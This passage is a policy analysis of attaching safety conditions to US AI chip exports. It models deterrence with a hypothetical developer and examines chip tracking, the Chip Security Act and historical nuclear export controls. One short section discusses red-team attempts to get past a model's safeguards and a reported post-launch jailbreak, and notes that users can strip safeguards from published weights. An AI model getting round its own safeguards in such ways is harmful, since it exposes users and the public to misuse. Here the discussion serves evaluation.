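The government's share of the proceeds gives it another reason to keep allowing sales, though probably a small one. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in its latest quarter. If the 25 per cent tariff had applied to the full price of all of them, the government would have collected about $600 million, a trivial part of the federal budget. The arrangement may do more to weaken the threat of refusal by showing buyers that the United States will sometimes accept money to set aside a security concern.

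BIS also has limited staff for investigating and punishing breaches. Feith told the Senate in June that additions to the Entity List were on course for their lowest total in a decade, despite growing evidence of smuggling. He knew of no new listings after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro in March over an alleged $2.5 billion diversion scheme. Either a lack of staff or a lack of political will could explain this, and a buyer would draw the same conclusion from both. Since then, the November rule has required BIS to review licence applications from five more countries. Judging whether Tarn had tested a model properly would add to that work.

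Defenders of one-state leverage can reply that most of the reversals concerned older or weaker chips. The ban on selling Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China has stayed in place throughout, even though Chinese companies found ways around it. Washington also showed in November that it could impose a costly rule on its most valuable company. And Tarn's country could not retaliate as China can, so cutting off Tarn would hurt the United States much less. For the newest chips and a medium-sized buyer, *q* is probably well above what one would infer from the record with China.

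### After the chips arrive

Revoking a licence does little about chips that have already arrived, and the United States has mostly accepted this. In mid-2026, BIS told legitimate data-centre operators that they could keep using and servicing chips they already had "until further notice" (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*, 2026). Under the November rule, operators that already serve restricted companies likewise risk limits on future supplies (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026).

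In the example, a delay before Tarn feels the loss of chips weakens the threat. If Tarn has just taken a large delivery and will not need more chips for three years, losing the supply does it no harm until then. With δ at 0.8, a loss of 2 a year that starts in the third year is equivalent to a loss of 5.12 today, compared with 8 if it started next year. Tarn would gain 8 by cheating, so it would cheat if chips were all it stood to lose. If the supplier also stopped sharing test results from the following year, the total loss would rise by 4 to 9.12, and Tarn would keep its promises. The threat to withhold chips can therefore work with a longer delay if the supplier can also withdraw something else at once.

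Buyers can create such a delay by stocking up. The Tech Portal reports that shortly before the November rule appeared, Chinese AI companies were trying to secure capacity at foreign data centres. A company that expected a safety condition could do the same before it took effect.

Old chips lose their value quickly at the frontier. According to Epoch, Nvidia claims that its Rubin design delivers 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of Blackwell. If two developers had the same power supply and only one could buy Rubin chips, the other would soon have less than a fifth of its rival's computing power. Losing future supply is therefore a serious threat to a company that wants to stay at the frontier. It matters less to a company that is content to run its existing model, and that model could still be dangerous if nobody has tested it.

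The supplier can also have more left to withhold if it delivers in instalments. If BIS licensed Tarn's order as ten shipments of 3,000 chips, Tarn would lose the other seven if it breached its commitments after the third. But Tarn would have to wait longer for a cluster big enough for a frontier training run, and would worry that Washington might add a new demand before each shipment. Servicing, spare parts and software updates could provide some leverage between deliveries. The words "until further notice" suggest that BIS wants to keep that possibility open.

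### Buyers in the Gulf and South-East Asia

The Gulf companies have no chip industry of their own to protect, so they have less reason than Beijing to refuse American chips. They would also find American chips hard to replace. By Epoch's figures, a B300 does 6.75 times as many 4-bit operations a second as Huawei's Ascend 950. If each GB300 counts as one B300, G42 would need about 236,000 Ascend 950s to match the 35,000 chips that the United States allowed it in November 2025. That is nearly a sixth of Huawei's 2026 output, and Humain would need as many again.

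They do have Chinese connections they can turn to for less demanding work. Winter-Levy reported in 2024 that Saudi Arabia was expanding joint ventures with Alibaba and SenseTime and had invested $400 million in Zhipu. He also thought China might soon compete in running finished models. A Gulf company that only wanted to run models for customers could therefore refuse American terms with less to lose than one that wanted to train frontier models.

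The greater difficulty may be getting Washington to carry out its threat. American technology companies want the Gulf's money, land and electricity, and several have approval to receive chips in the Emirates. If the United States cut off an Emirati partner for skipping a safety test, American companies with projects there would probably suffer too and would complain to the government. The government has more freedom before it approves the next large expansion, because it can then delay a new project without disrupting an existing one.

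In South-East Asia, the Chinese connection is through customers, since many operators there rent their chips to Chinese companies. Megaspeed alone bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years, according to The Tech Portal. These operators depend on American supply as much as the Gulf companies do, and the November rule threatens the business many of them bought the chips for. Garekar (2026) reports in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* that Singapore first responded by saying it was studying the details, and warns that the rule could end the region's data-centre boom. In the week before the rule appeared, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. That announcement may have been a response to the Megaspeed scandal, to American pressure behind the scenes, or to domestic concerns about electricity.

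An operator that has just lost its Chinese customers will value American chips less, so it will accept fewer new conditions to get them. Fedasiuk notes that the rule also doesn't cover other markets where the same business could grow. If Washington wanted safety commitments in the region, it would do better to seek them from companies that train their own models, such as Tarn. These companies can carry out the commitments themselves and would lose little revenue if Chinese tenants left.

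## Can the supplier tell whether the commitments are kept?

A threat to cut off supply deters only the breaches that the supplier is likely to discover. US officials might notice that thousands of chips are missing from a data centre, and Congress may soon require measures that make this easier. Officials are much less likely to notice that a foreign developer cut its safety tests short, and no published chip rule gives them a way to find out.

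### How much detection is enough?

In the running example, Tarn gains 8 by breaking both its promises. If Tarn has no outside supply and the supplier always carries out its threat, Tarn loses 12 by being discovered when the supplier also makes safety promises, and 8 when the supplier makes none.

Let *p* now be the probability that the supplier discovers a breach in time to respond the following year. Under the mutual agreement, Tarn keeps its promises if

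8 ≤ 12*p*,

which means *p* must be at least two-thirds. Under the one-sided bargain the condition is 8 ≤ 8*p*, so the supplier must be certain to discover the breach. Tarn could also break one promise and keep the other. It would gain less that way, so a lower chance of discovery would deter it.

| Breach | Tarn's gain | *p* needed if both sides make safety promises | *p* needed if only Tarn does |
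|---|---|---|---|
| Renting chips to a barred company | 2 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| Skipping the tests | 6 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Both | 8 | 2/3 | 1 |

The supplier will probably be better at detecting some breaches than others. Suppose it has a 90 per cent chance of detecting a forbidden rental and a 30 per cent chance of detecting skipped tests. Even under the mutual agreement, Tarn's expected loss from skipping the tests is 3.6 and its gain is 6, so it would screen its customers carefully and skip the tests. Linking the issues lets the supplier punish a safety breach by withholding chips, but it doesn't help the supplier detect the breach.

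False alarms make the problem worse. Let *f* be the yearly chance that the supplier wrongly accuses an honest Tarn and ends cooperation. The mutual agreement is worth 3 a year to Tarn, and with δ at 0.8 Tarn keeps its promises if

8 ≤ 0.8(*p* − *f*) × 3/(1 − 0.8(1 − *f*)).

If *f* is 5 per cent, *p* must be at least 0.85. If *f* is 10 per cent, even certain detection (*p* = 1) is not enough, because Tarn expects to lose the chips soon anyway.

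### Where the chips are

An inspector can visit Tarn's data centre and count the chips. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Avellar (2026) considers such visits effective but too expensive for routine use. Video inspections cost less but are less reliable.

Even after a supplier counts its chips, it can remain unclear whether any were diverted. Megaspeed, the Singapore-based customer under investigation, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, but Nvidia found about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to reporting quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the company "counted every one", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The other 50,000 or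 so could be in storage, at another site or in China, and a count at the known sites can't show which.

A cheaper method measures how long a chip takes to answer a signal. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip returns a signed reply, since recent AI chips can prove their identity cryptographically. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets its reply after four milliseconds, the round trip was at most 1,200 kilometres, so the chip is within 600 kilometres of the server and not in China. A slow reply shows much less, because network delay could also cause it.

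Engineers have demonstrated the method on H100s, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a software version would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. It would give little information about chips in transit or in a warehouse, as Avellar notes. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* says that tamper-proof hardware would be more secure than software but would need considerable research, and argues that software would still deter large-scale smuggling.

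Nvidia's own tool, Fleet Intelligence, runs on a customer's servers and reports on the chips in them. On 30 November Nvidia said it would require some foreign cloud companies that specialise in AI to use the tool, so that they could show US auditors which chips they have and where, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The tool covers more than 100,000 processors, a small number given that Megaspeed alone imported at least 136,000. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia doesn't automatically receive location data from every customer that uses the tool. Nvidia also hasn't said what will happen to a customer that refuses to use it, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

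### How many chips have gone astray?

Estimates of smuggling give a rough idea of how well the existing checks work. CNAS (2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024. Epoch gives the 90 per cent range for this estimate as 20,000 to 800,000. CNAS combined press reports with a search of three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The stock sellers described implied about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS warned that these data were patchy and probably unreliable.

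Epoch's later estimate is the one Feith gave the Senate, the equivalent of 660,000 H100s through 2025. Its 90 per cent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch estimated the same quantity in two ways:

- It added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. This gave a median of about 530,000.
- It multiplied the number of sellers on the Chinese grey market by the amount each sold, then added an allowance for chips that bypassed those sellers. This gave about 700,000.

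The known allegations involve about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for roughly nine-tenths of that total, and neither is settled. If the Megaspeed chips turn out never to have reached China, the total falls by more than a third.

To estimate total smuggling from known cases, Epoch had to assume what share of smuggled computing power eventually becomes public. Its median is about 25 per cent, based partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The range is 10 to 80 per cent in its main text and 10 to 60 per cent in a footnote. A 25 per cent chance of discovery would be just enough to stop Tarn renting chips to a barred company under the one-sided bargain. But the chance of catching a particular company within a year could be lower, because Epoch's figure is a share of all smuggled computing power and includes smuggling that becomes public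 long after the event.

The supplier can also check trade statistics. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch says the gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Countries often record the same trade differently, so the gap is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove smuggling.

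### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring some form of tracking. The Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment, up from 180 days in the original bill, to ensure that advanced chips sent abroad have a "chip security mechanism" to show whether anyone has diverted them. The term is broad enough to include site audits and location signals, and a draft from the House Rules Committee (2025) also allowed certificates from American companies that control the chips. Exporters would have to tell BIS when a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was where it should be.

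In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

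The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill the same month. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports, citing unnamed sources, that by early December congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

The Act's usefulness would depend on which mechanism Commerce chooses. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the text calls for "periodic" audits but doesn't require them to be unannounced. An audit that the buyer expects is weaker evidence than a surprise one.

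The Act would help officials find chips but would not let them switch the chips off. The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* notes that the Act's text rules out reading it as requiring a kill switch. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that Foster plans a stricter bill next year that would require each advanced chip to verify an operating licence before it could connect. That licence is similar to the one CNAS proposed in 2024.

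### Who uses the chips, and for what

Nvidia's tool can show that 30,000 chips are in Tarn's building, but not who is using them, as TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out. The supplier needs customer checks to find that out. A seller can search company registers for links between a buyer and a barred company, and can compare the buyer's stated use for the chips with its actual line of business. Avellar considers ownership checks a good screen before a sale but says they can't serve as continuous monitoring. The remote access rule partly fills that gap by requiring a data centre's customer records.

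Finding out what the chips compute is harder. A data centre's workload records can show how many chips a customer used, for how long and how they were connected. If they showed that Tarn used 30,000 chips for three months, an inspector could conclude that it had enough computing power to train a frontier model. But Tarn could have used the same computing power to answer customers' queries or run hundreds of small experiments. Records of traffic between chips would help, because chips that train one model together exchange data constantly. Even so, these records would not show what the model had learned, because a training run on ordinary web text could look the same as one on papers about pathogens.

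### What the hardware could attest

Hardware-enabled mechanisms are features in a chip, or in the equipment around it, that report or limit how someone uses the chip. Some can attest to a fact, which means they produce a signed digital statement that an outsider can check without seeing the owner's data.

Hardware mechanisms for verifying or enforcing commitments are at very different stages of development. Nvidia's current chips can attest to their identity and configuration, and location checks need only modest additions. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes features that could confirm how many chips a cluster links together and, where regulations allowed it, limit that number. Secure ways to throttle a chip or require it to hold a renewable licence may need years of research.

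The most ambitious proposal is for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. A secure processor would sit beside each AI chip in a tamper-resistant case and check the work sent to the chip against rules that the parties could inspect and update. It might confirm that no training run in a data centre exceeded an agreed size, or that a large run stopped at set points for testing. The design is still at the research stage. Even if it worked, it could prove only that a specified test program ran on a specified model when used to verify testing, and people would still have to judge whether the test was good.

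Foreign buyers may also distrust the tracking. Fleet Intelligence sends its data to a service that Nvidia runs. The software on the customer's servers is open to inspection, but Nvidia, an American company, controls both the chips and the service. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* argues that a government tracking mandate would make foreign buyers doubt the security and privacy of American technology. Opponents of the Act also cite the Clipper chip, an American encryption device of the 1990s with a backdoor for officials. A researcher found a major flaw in it in 1994, and only one commercial phone ever used it, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*. The Chip Security Act doesn't require a backdoor, but a foreign buyer would find it hard to confirm that a chip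 has none.

In a reciprocal agreement, the same problem would arise for American data centres. If Alder used its chips' attestations to show that it had kept to the agreed limits, Tarn's government would have to trust statements signed with keys that an American company created. A mechanism that both sides could trust would need a design that both had examined, samples that either could take apart, and landmark servers that no single state ran. Nvidia has no commercial reason to provide these for a US export rule.

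A supplier could still encourage secure features through its licensing rules, as Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress proposed in rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*. For customers in less trusted countries, he would have cut the AI Diffusion Rule's licence-free limit from about 1,700 H100s a year to about 200, but kept the higher limit for chips with certified features to guard against smuggling or misuse. Chip companies would have had to prove that the features worked. His proposal excluded China and Russia because a determined state might defeat any such mechanism.

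The rule that Burga wanted to amend is no longer in force, but BIS could do something similar with the licences it now requires for Malaysia and its neighbours. It might exempt moderate orders of certified chips. Buyers would see this as a new benefit, whereas Burga's version gave them only what they already had. BIS could also certify chips that record large training runs, which would tie the scheme more closely to safety.

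### Whether anyone tested the model

Avellar's list of methods covers locations, buyers and declared uses, but not model testing. A supplier could ask Tarn for its test reports, but these would show only what Tarn claims to have done. An outside evaluator could check those claims by examining the test records and repeating a sample of the tests on the model.

The evaluator would also have to confirm that Tarn tested the same model it released. Comparing digital fingerprints of the tested and released weights would confirm this, since any change to the weights changes the fingerprint. But developers often update models after release, so the parties would have to agree which updates are large enough to need new tests.

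Results that suggest danger are easier to interpret than results that suggest safety. If Tarn's model produces a workable plan for making a pathogen, it has a dangerous ability. If it doesn't, it may lack the ability, or the evaluator may have asked the wrong questions. This makes it tempting to write a licence condition that requires a set period of testing, because an official can easily check whether Tarn spent four months testing, but not whether it used them well. Tarn could satisfy such a condition with four months of undemanding tests.

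Employees would know whether their company had done the safety testing. In May 2026 the US Senate passed a bill that would give whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the fines collected after they report illegal chip exports, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. If testing became a licence condition, a similar reward might persuade an engineer at Tarn to report that the company had skipped it. This could be the cheapest way to raise *p* for the safety promise, though an engineer in a small national industry would take a considerable personal risk by reporting.

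### Whether the safeguards work

An evaluator can also try to get past a model's safeguards. Suppose 300 attempts all fail. If they are a random sample of the attempts users will make, the evaluator can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 per cent of users' attempts will succeed. But 1 per cent of a million attempts would still be 10,000 successes. Real attackers also try things the evaluator didn't think of, so even that confidence is too high.

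Safeguards can therefore fail after a developer has kept every promise about testing. The jailbreak that reportedly led to the order against Anthropic in June came to light within days of the model's launch. A supplier that wanted working safeguards would have to require continued monitoring, prompt reports of failures, and repairs. It could check whether Tarn responded to a known failure, which is easier than proving that no unknown failures remain. But if Tarn publishes its weights, users can remove the safeguards from their own copies, which Tarn can't repair.

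### What one state can see, and what inspectors could

The United States has sources of information that no international body is likely to have. Its intelligence agencies can intercept communications and recruit informants, and its prosecutors can compel American sellers to produce records. BIS can also make site access a condition of a licence, and it doesn't have to tell Tarn what it suspects.

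This secrecy makes it easier to discover a breach but harder to prove one to others. If Washington cuts Tarn off on the basis of an intercepted message, it may be unable to show the message to Tarn's government or to other suppliers. Tarn would also find it hard to correct a mistake, so *f* could rise along with *p*. The supplier also has interests besides accuracy, so it might overlook skipped tests by a company building data centres for American firms, and investigate one of their competitors more thoroughly.

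BIS would also need outside help. The administration requested $450 million for BIS for 2027, but Avellar says this would not fully close the gap in its resources. Avellar suggests that BIS accredit private auditors, though no such system exists yet. Auditors could start counting chips fairly soon, but judging safety tests would take different expertise.

An international inspectorate would see only what its member states agreed to show it. It could count chips at declared sites, compare workload records with power use, and test models on the developer's own computers without removing the weights. It might tell members only whether Tarn had met the agreed standard.

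Tarn may accept this more readily than a visit from American officials. A US inspector who examined Tarn's unreleased model would learn things that Alder would like to know, and Tarn could not be sure they would never reach Alder. Inspectors from several countries could also leak information, so the inspectorate would need strict secrecy rules. But it could inspect Alder too. Under a reciprocal agreement, those inspections would give Tarn's government evidence that the supplier was keeping its own promises. BIS could hardly provide that evidence about American companies.

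Inspectors would have trouble with undeclared sites, and a government could delay their visits, a familiar problem from nuclear inspections. They would also need to know how many chips should be at each site. According to Rehman, the Chip Security Act would allow, but not require, the Commerce Department to keep a record of every exported chip's location and user. Rehman thinks such records could later help verify a treaty. Avellar similarly suggests that methods developed for export controls could later serve international agreements on AI.

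The two kinds of evidence would be most useful together. Suppose US sources would reveal a skipped test 30 per cent of the time and inspectors would find one 40 per cent of the time, independently of each other. Together they would detect 58 per cent of skipped tests, enough to deter Tarn under the mutual agreement but not under the one-sided bargain. The United States could also tell the inspectors where to look. If they then found the breach themselves, Tarn's government and the other suppliers could examine the evidence without anyone revealing an intelligence source.

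## What happened when nuclear fuel and supercomputers were sold on conditions?

Whether buyers accepted conditions on nuclear fuel and supercomputers depended in large part on what alternatives they had. In 1978 the United States decided to sell nuclear fuel and reactors only to countries that let international inspectors into all their civilian nuclear facilities. India refused, and other suppliers fuelled its power station at Tarapur. South Korea, under joint pressure from the United States, France and Canada, began in 1976 to give up its plan to buy a plutonium plant. Supercomputer buyers accepted strict terms while two countries made nearly all the machines, but the terms mattered less once ordinary computers caught up.

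The conditions on nuclear fuel and supercomputer sales were meant to keep uranium, plutonium and computing power out of weapons programmes, not to prevent reactor accidents. The strictest nuclear conditions covered all of a buyer's nuclear work, including work with equipment it had made itself. A safety commitment from an AI developer would need to be as broad, or the developer could train its riskiest models on chips from other sources.

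### The 1978 Act

Reactor fuel and bomb material can come from the same plants. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, to a few per cent for most power reactors and to about 90 per cent for a bomb. Reprocessing spent fuel recovers plutonium, which can also be used in a bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses inspections, seals and material accounts, together called safeguards, to check that nobody diverts uranium or plutonium to weapons.

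The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 required full-scope safeguards, which cover all of a buyer's peaceful nuclear activities rather than only what the supplier sells. Under the U.S. Code's *Additional export criterion and procedures*, a country without recognised nuclear weapons could get American nuclear exports only if the IAEA had these safeguards in place at the time of the export. A buyer could no longer use American fuel in an inspected reactor while making plutonium in an uninspected one. The condition applied to licence applications filed more than eighteen months after 10 March 1978, and to earlier ones if the first shipment would leave at least two years after that date.

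The Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued a licence only after the executive branch had judged that the export would not harm US security. The President could waive the new condition, and Congress could then block the export.

U.S. Congress' *Public Law 95-242* (1978) also committed the United States to providing a reliable supply of fuel to countries with policies against proliferation, and required the Commission to approve exports promptly once they met the legal requirements. To protect the supplier, the U.S. Code requires new cooperation agreements to include the buyer's guarantee that safeguards will apply to American material for as long as the buyer holds it, even if one side ends the agreement.

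### Tarapur

India already had an agreement, which contained no terms on opening other facilities. American firms had built the Tarapur station, north of Bombay. In Lok Sabha's *Supply of nuclear fuel by USA* (1980), a record of India's lower house, Foreign Minister P. V. Narasimha Rao says that under the 1963 agreement the United States would supply the station's fuel until October 1993 and India would use no other fuel there.

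In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied. India had promised its suppliers peaceful use without specifying whether an explosion could count, and it called this one peaceful. G42's commitment to develop AI "responsibly" would have the same weakness if its unpublished terms are no more specific.

American deliveries then became unreliable. A 7.6-tonne consignment due in September 1977 was late because Congress was still considering the new Act, according to a government statement in Lok Sabha (1978). President Carter promised India's parliament in January 1978 that the fuel would come. In 1980 he approved two more shipments against the Commission's advice, and the Senate narrowly allowed them. By then India could see that each delivery would be fought over in Washington, despite the 1963 agreement.

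India still refused full-scope safeguards. It argued that the United States could not add a condition halfway through a contract, and that the non-proliferation treaty discriminated in favour of countries that already had the bomb. In July 1982 the United States proposed that France take over the fuel supply, as Rao told India's upper house (Rajya Sabha, 1982).

The United States looked for another supplier to replace it because India could retaliate if the fuel stopped. Tarapur held years of spent American fuel containing plutonium, and India claimed the right to remove the safeguards from that fuel and reprocess it if the United States broke the contract. Business India (1993) says that the French supply averted this confrontation. France was therefore an approved substitute, not a competitor undercutting American terms. The arrangement let the United States obey its own law and keep inspectors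 at Tarapur, but India did not have to open its other facilities.

Each side accused the other of breaking the agreement, with India citing the undelivered fuel. The Wisconsin Project's *Tarapur*, a legal brief from an American group that favours strict export controls, argued that India was in breach because it planned to treat the plutonium as free of restrictions after 1993. The brief urged Washington to have France suspend deliveries at once, since the United States would lose that remedy when the agreement expired. The group's *Stopping the Indian Bomb* complained more generally that the controls attached to American nuclear exports were "hardly used at all".

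The point about 1993 also applies to chip licences with a known end date. In the running example, Tarn gains 2 by renting chips to a barred company and loses the equivalent of 8 if the supplier then cuts it off permanently. If only three years of supply remain, the loss is 2(0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512), or about 3.9. If one year remains, the loss is 1.6, which is less than the gain, so Tarn would cheat. A supplier that wants its conditions to hold to the end has to make renewal likely or find another penalty.

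France also stopped supplying fuel when the agreement ran out. A news report reposted by Sikh Heritage Education says that France had told India it would supply no more after 1993 unless India opened all its nuclear facilities to inspectors. Down To Earth's *France stops supply of uranium* (1993) reports that some Indian officials saw this as a ploy to make India sign the non-proliferation treaty. India kept accepting inspectors at Tarapur but never accepted the wider condition. China supplied fuel in the mid-1990s and Russia in 2001, so the station kept running despite two suppliers' refusals.

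### The suppliers' rule and the exception for India

In addition to using its own law, the United States created the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) in direct response to India's 1974 nuclear test, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2011). The group, which included the Soviet Union from the start, adopted its first guidelines in January 1976. Members were to avoid selling enrichment and reprocessing plants to countries that had none, but they could still sell reactors, with safeguards on what they sold.

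The American condition was therefore stricter than the group's. A buyer that disliked it could go to another member, as India did in 1988 when the Soviet Union agreed to sell it two large reactors. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme with help from foreign suppliers. The group then agreed in 1992, under American pressure, to require full-scope safeguards for new exports, fourteen years after the United States had adopted the condition alone.

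Russia, a member of the group, shipped fuel to Tarapur in 2001 despite the new rule, saying the station needed it for safety. The US State Department called the shipment a violation of Russia's commitments, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Complaints over Russian fuel shipments*. But the group had no court or penalties, so the United States could only protest.

Four years later the United States reversed its own position. In July 2005 President Bush announced that he would seek full civil nuclear cooperation with India as part of a broader partnership. According to the Congressional Research Service, a law of December 2006 let him waive several requirements for India. In September 2008 the NSG, which decides by consensus, exempted India from the full-scope rule after heavy American lobbying. India agreed to separate its civilian facilities from its military ones and to let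 inspectors into the civilian ones, but it kept its weapons and the plants that served them.

On a favourable reading, the exception brought under inspection several Indian reactors that the old rule had left out. India had refused for thirty years to accept the full condition, so the suppliers gave up something they were not going to get. But the exception also showed other buyers that a large enough country could wait for the condition to be waived. It also became harder to object when China sold reactors to Pakistan, which had not accepted full-scope safeguards either. A supplier group can keep a member from undercutting a condition to win a sale, but it has much less control when its leading member wants an exception.

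### Two explanations for why so few states got the bomb

Tarapur is one dispute, and India was an unusually determined buyer. Two political scientists who studied the whole record reached different conclusions about what worked. Miller credits the threat of American sanctions (*The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, 2014), while Gheorghe credits cooperation among suppliers (*Proliferation and the logic of the nuclear market*, 2019).

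| | Miller | Gheorghe |
|---|---|---|
| Main claim | A credible US threat kept dependent states from starting weapons programmes | Competing suppliers helped states get the bomb, and a suppliers' cartel stopped them |
| Evidence | Statistics on countries worldwide, 1950–2000; a data set of US sanctions | The suppliers of 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment and reprocessing plants |
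| Case studies | South Korea, Taiwan | India, South Korea, Romania |
| Change over time | Nearly a dozen programmes began in 1960–80, only a couple since | Seven states got the bomb in 1945–74, two in 1975–90, one in 1991–2014 |
| Turning point | The late 1970s, when US law made the threat credible | 1975, when the NSG began |

The count of new programmes comes from Brown University's *Nicholas Miller*, a profile written when he had just finished his doctorate.

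American sanctions have rarely stopped a nuclear programme that was already running. Miller argues that their successes are hard to see because the states with most to lose never start one. Suppose that fifty states would like a bomb and forty of them depend on the United States. If the threat of sanctions deters all forty and the other ten go ahead despite sanctions, someone who counts only imposed sanctions will find ten failures and miss the forty successes.

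Likewise, if BIS never revoked a chip licence over safety testing, that might mean that buyers were testing as promised or that nobody was checking. It would be impossible to tell which from the number of revocations.

Miller finds that states dependent on the United States became less likely to seek nuclear weapons after the sanctions laws took effect in the late 1970s. Dependent states are often allies under American protection, which gives them less need for a bomb. But that protection doesn't easily explain the timing, because many of them had it before the laws too.

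Gheorghe describes how competition between suppliers weakens the conditions they attach to sales. Each supplier fears that a rival will take the sale, so it offers a lower price, a better product or looser terms. India took advantage of this in the 1950s. Homi Bhabha, who ran its nuclear programme, accepted an invitation to Moscow just as the Americans were arranging to build a reactor near Bombay, and Indian officials later told the Americans what the Soviet Union was offering. India also refused international safeguards on imported facilities and negotiated separate terms with each seller.

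Her counts fit the argument, but they are small, and other things changed in the same years. The non-proliferation treaty came into force in 1970, and both the American sanctions policy and the NSG date from the mid-1970s, so the slowdown alone cannot show which of them caused it. Two reviewers made a similar criticism of Miller's later book. They thought he had paid too little attention to suppliers, including the NSG, according to ISSF, an online forum for historians and political scientists.

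South Korea appears in both studies. In the early 1970s, worried that American troops would leave, it arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France and heavy-water reactors, which suit plutonium production, from Canada. The United States threatened to withhold finance for reactors it had already sold to South Korea and to end all nuclear trade with the country. It also approached France and Canada. France agreed to withdraw if it was compensated, and Canada said it would refuse to supply the reactors unless Seoul cancelled the French plant. Seoul began to back down in January 1976.

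Miller describes this as a dependent state yielding to an American threat, and Gheorghe describes it as a buyer with no supplier left. Both descriptions are accurate, and the case doesn't establish whether the threat would have worked if France had insisted on selling. Washington did treat the French sale as a serious problem, though no ally depended on the United States more than South Korea did. Even after South Korea gave way, its scientists kept experimenting with enrichment in a laboratory without safeguards, and the government ended its weapons ambitions only around 1981.

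Romania complied less. It signed the non-proliferation treaty, bought five reactors from Canada, and in 1978 bought spent-fuel handling equipment from a company in France, which was by then a member of the NSG. The company offered a better price and less intrusive inspections than an American competitor. Helped by these weaker checks, Romania's government broke the conditions it had accepted when its scientists used the equipment in 1985 to extract a small amount of plutonium. Suppliers later became more cautious, which kept Romania from going much further, and it dropped the effort after the revolution of 1989.

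The two findings can both be right because they concern different stages. The threat of sanctions affects whether a state starts a nuclear weapons programme, and suppliers affect whether it can finish one. Gheorghe thinks sanctions will probably fail if the buyer can still get the technology, and points out that Iran and North Korea obtained enrichment equipment from Pakistan, which was outside the NSG. Miller's results suggest that many states never start a programme.

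But his results support a chip licence less strongly than they first seem to. A state that sought the bomb risked losing American aid, trade and military protection. Bell (2023) likewise attributes the success of US policy to military and economic power as well as to civilian nuclear supply. A company that skips a safety test risks losing only its chips, unless Washington is willing to risk much more of the relationship.

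Buyers may also doubt that good behaviour will be rewarded. In 2019 CNAS argued that American threats had lost value because the United States could not credibly offer relief to countries that gave in. It noted that sanctions on Iraq stayed in place after Iraq had dismantled its weapons programmes. India's experience at Tarapur gave buyers a similar reason for doubt, because the fuel supply became uncertain while the contract still had years to run.

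### The Emirates and Saudi Arabia

In 2009 the United States obtained the strictest terms yet when the United Arab Emirates agreed to give up enrichment and reprocessing in return for nuclear cooperation. This promise became known as the "gold standard". The UAE was asking for something new and had no nuclear industry to protect, so accepting the condition brought it a clear benefit. The agreement worked in that the UAE bought reactors, from a South Korean company, and has built no enrichment plant.

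However, the promise depended on what the UAE's neighbours got. The agreement entitles the UAE to terms at least as favourable as those the United States gives other Middle Eastern states without nuclear weapons. Gheorghe reports that in 2015, after the nuclear deal allowed Iran to enrich uranium, the UAE announced that it no longer felt bound by its promise.

Saudi Arabia held out for fewer restrictions. It had long said that it could turn to China or Russia, which have different standards, according to Cyprus Mail's *US says it reaches nuclear power deal with Saudi Arabia* (2026). On 22 July 2026 it signed an agreement with the United States that leaves open both enrichment and reprocessing. Successive US administrations and members of Congress had argued for years over whether to insist that the Saudis give up both, according to Mondaq's *United States Opens A New Chapter In Civil Nuclear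 Cooperation*.

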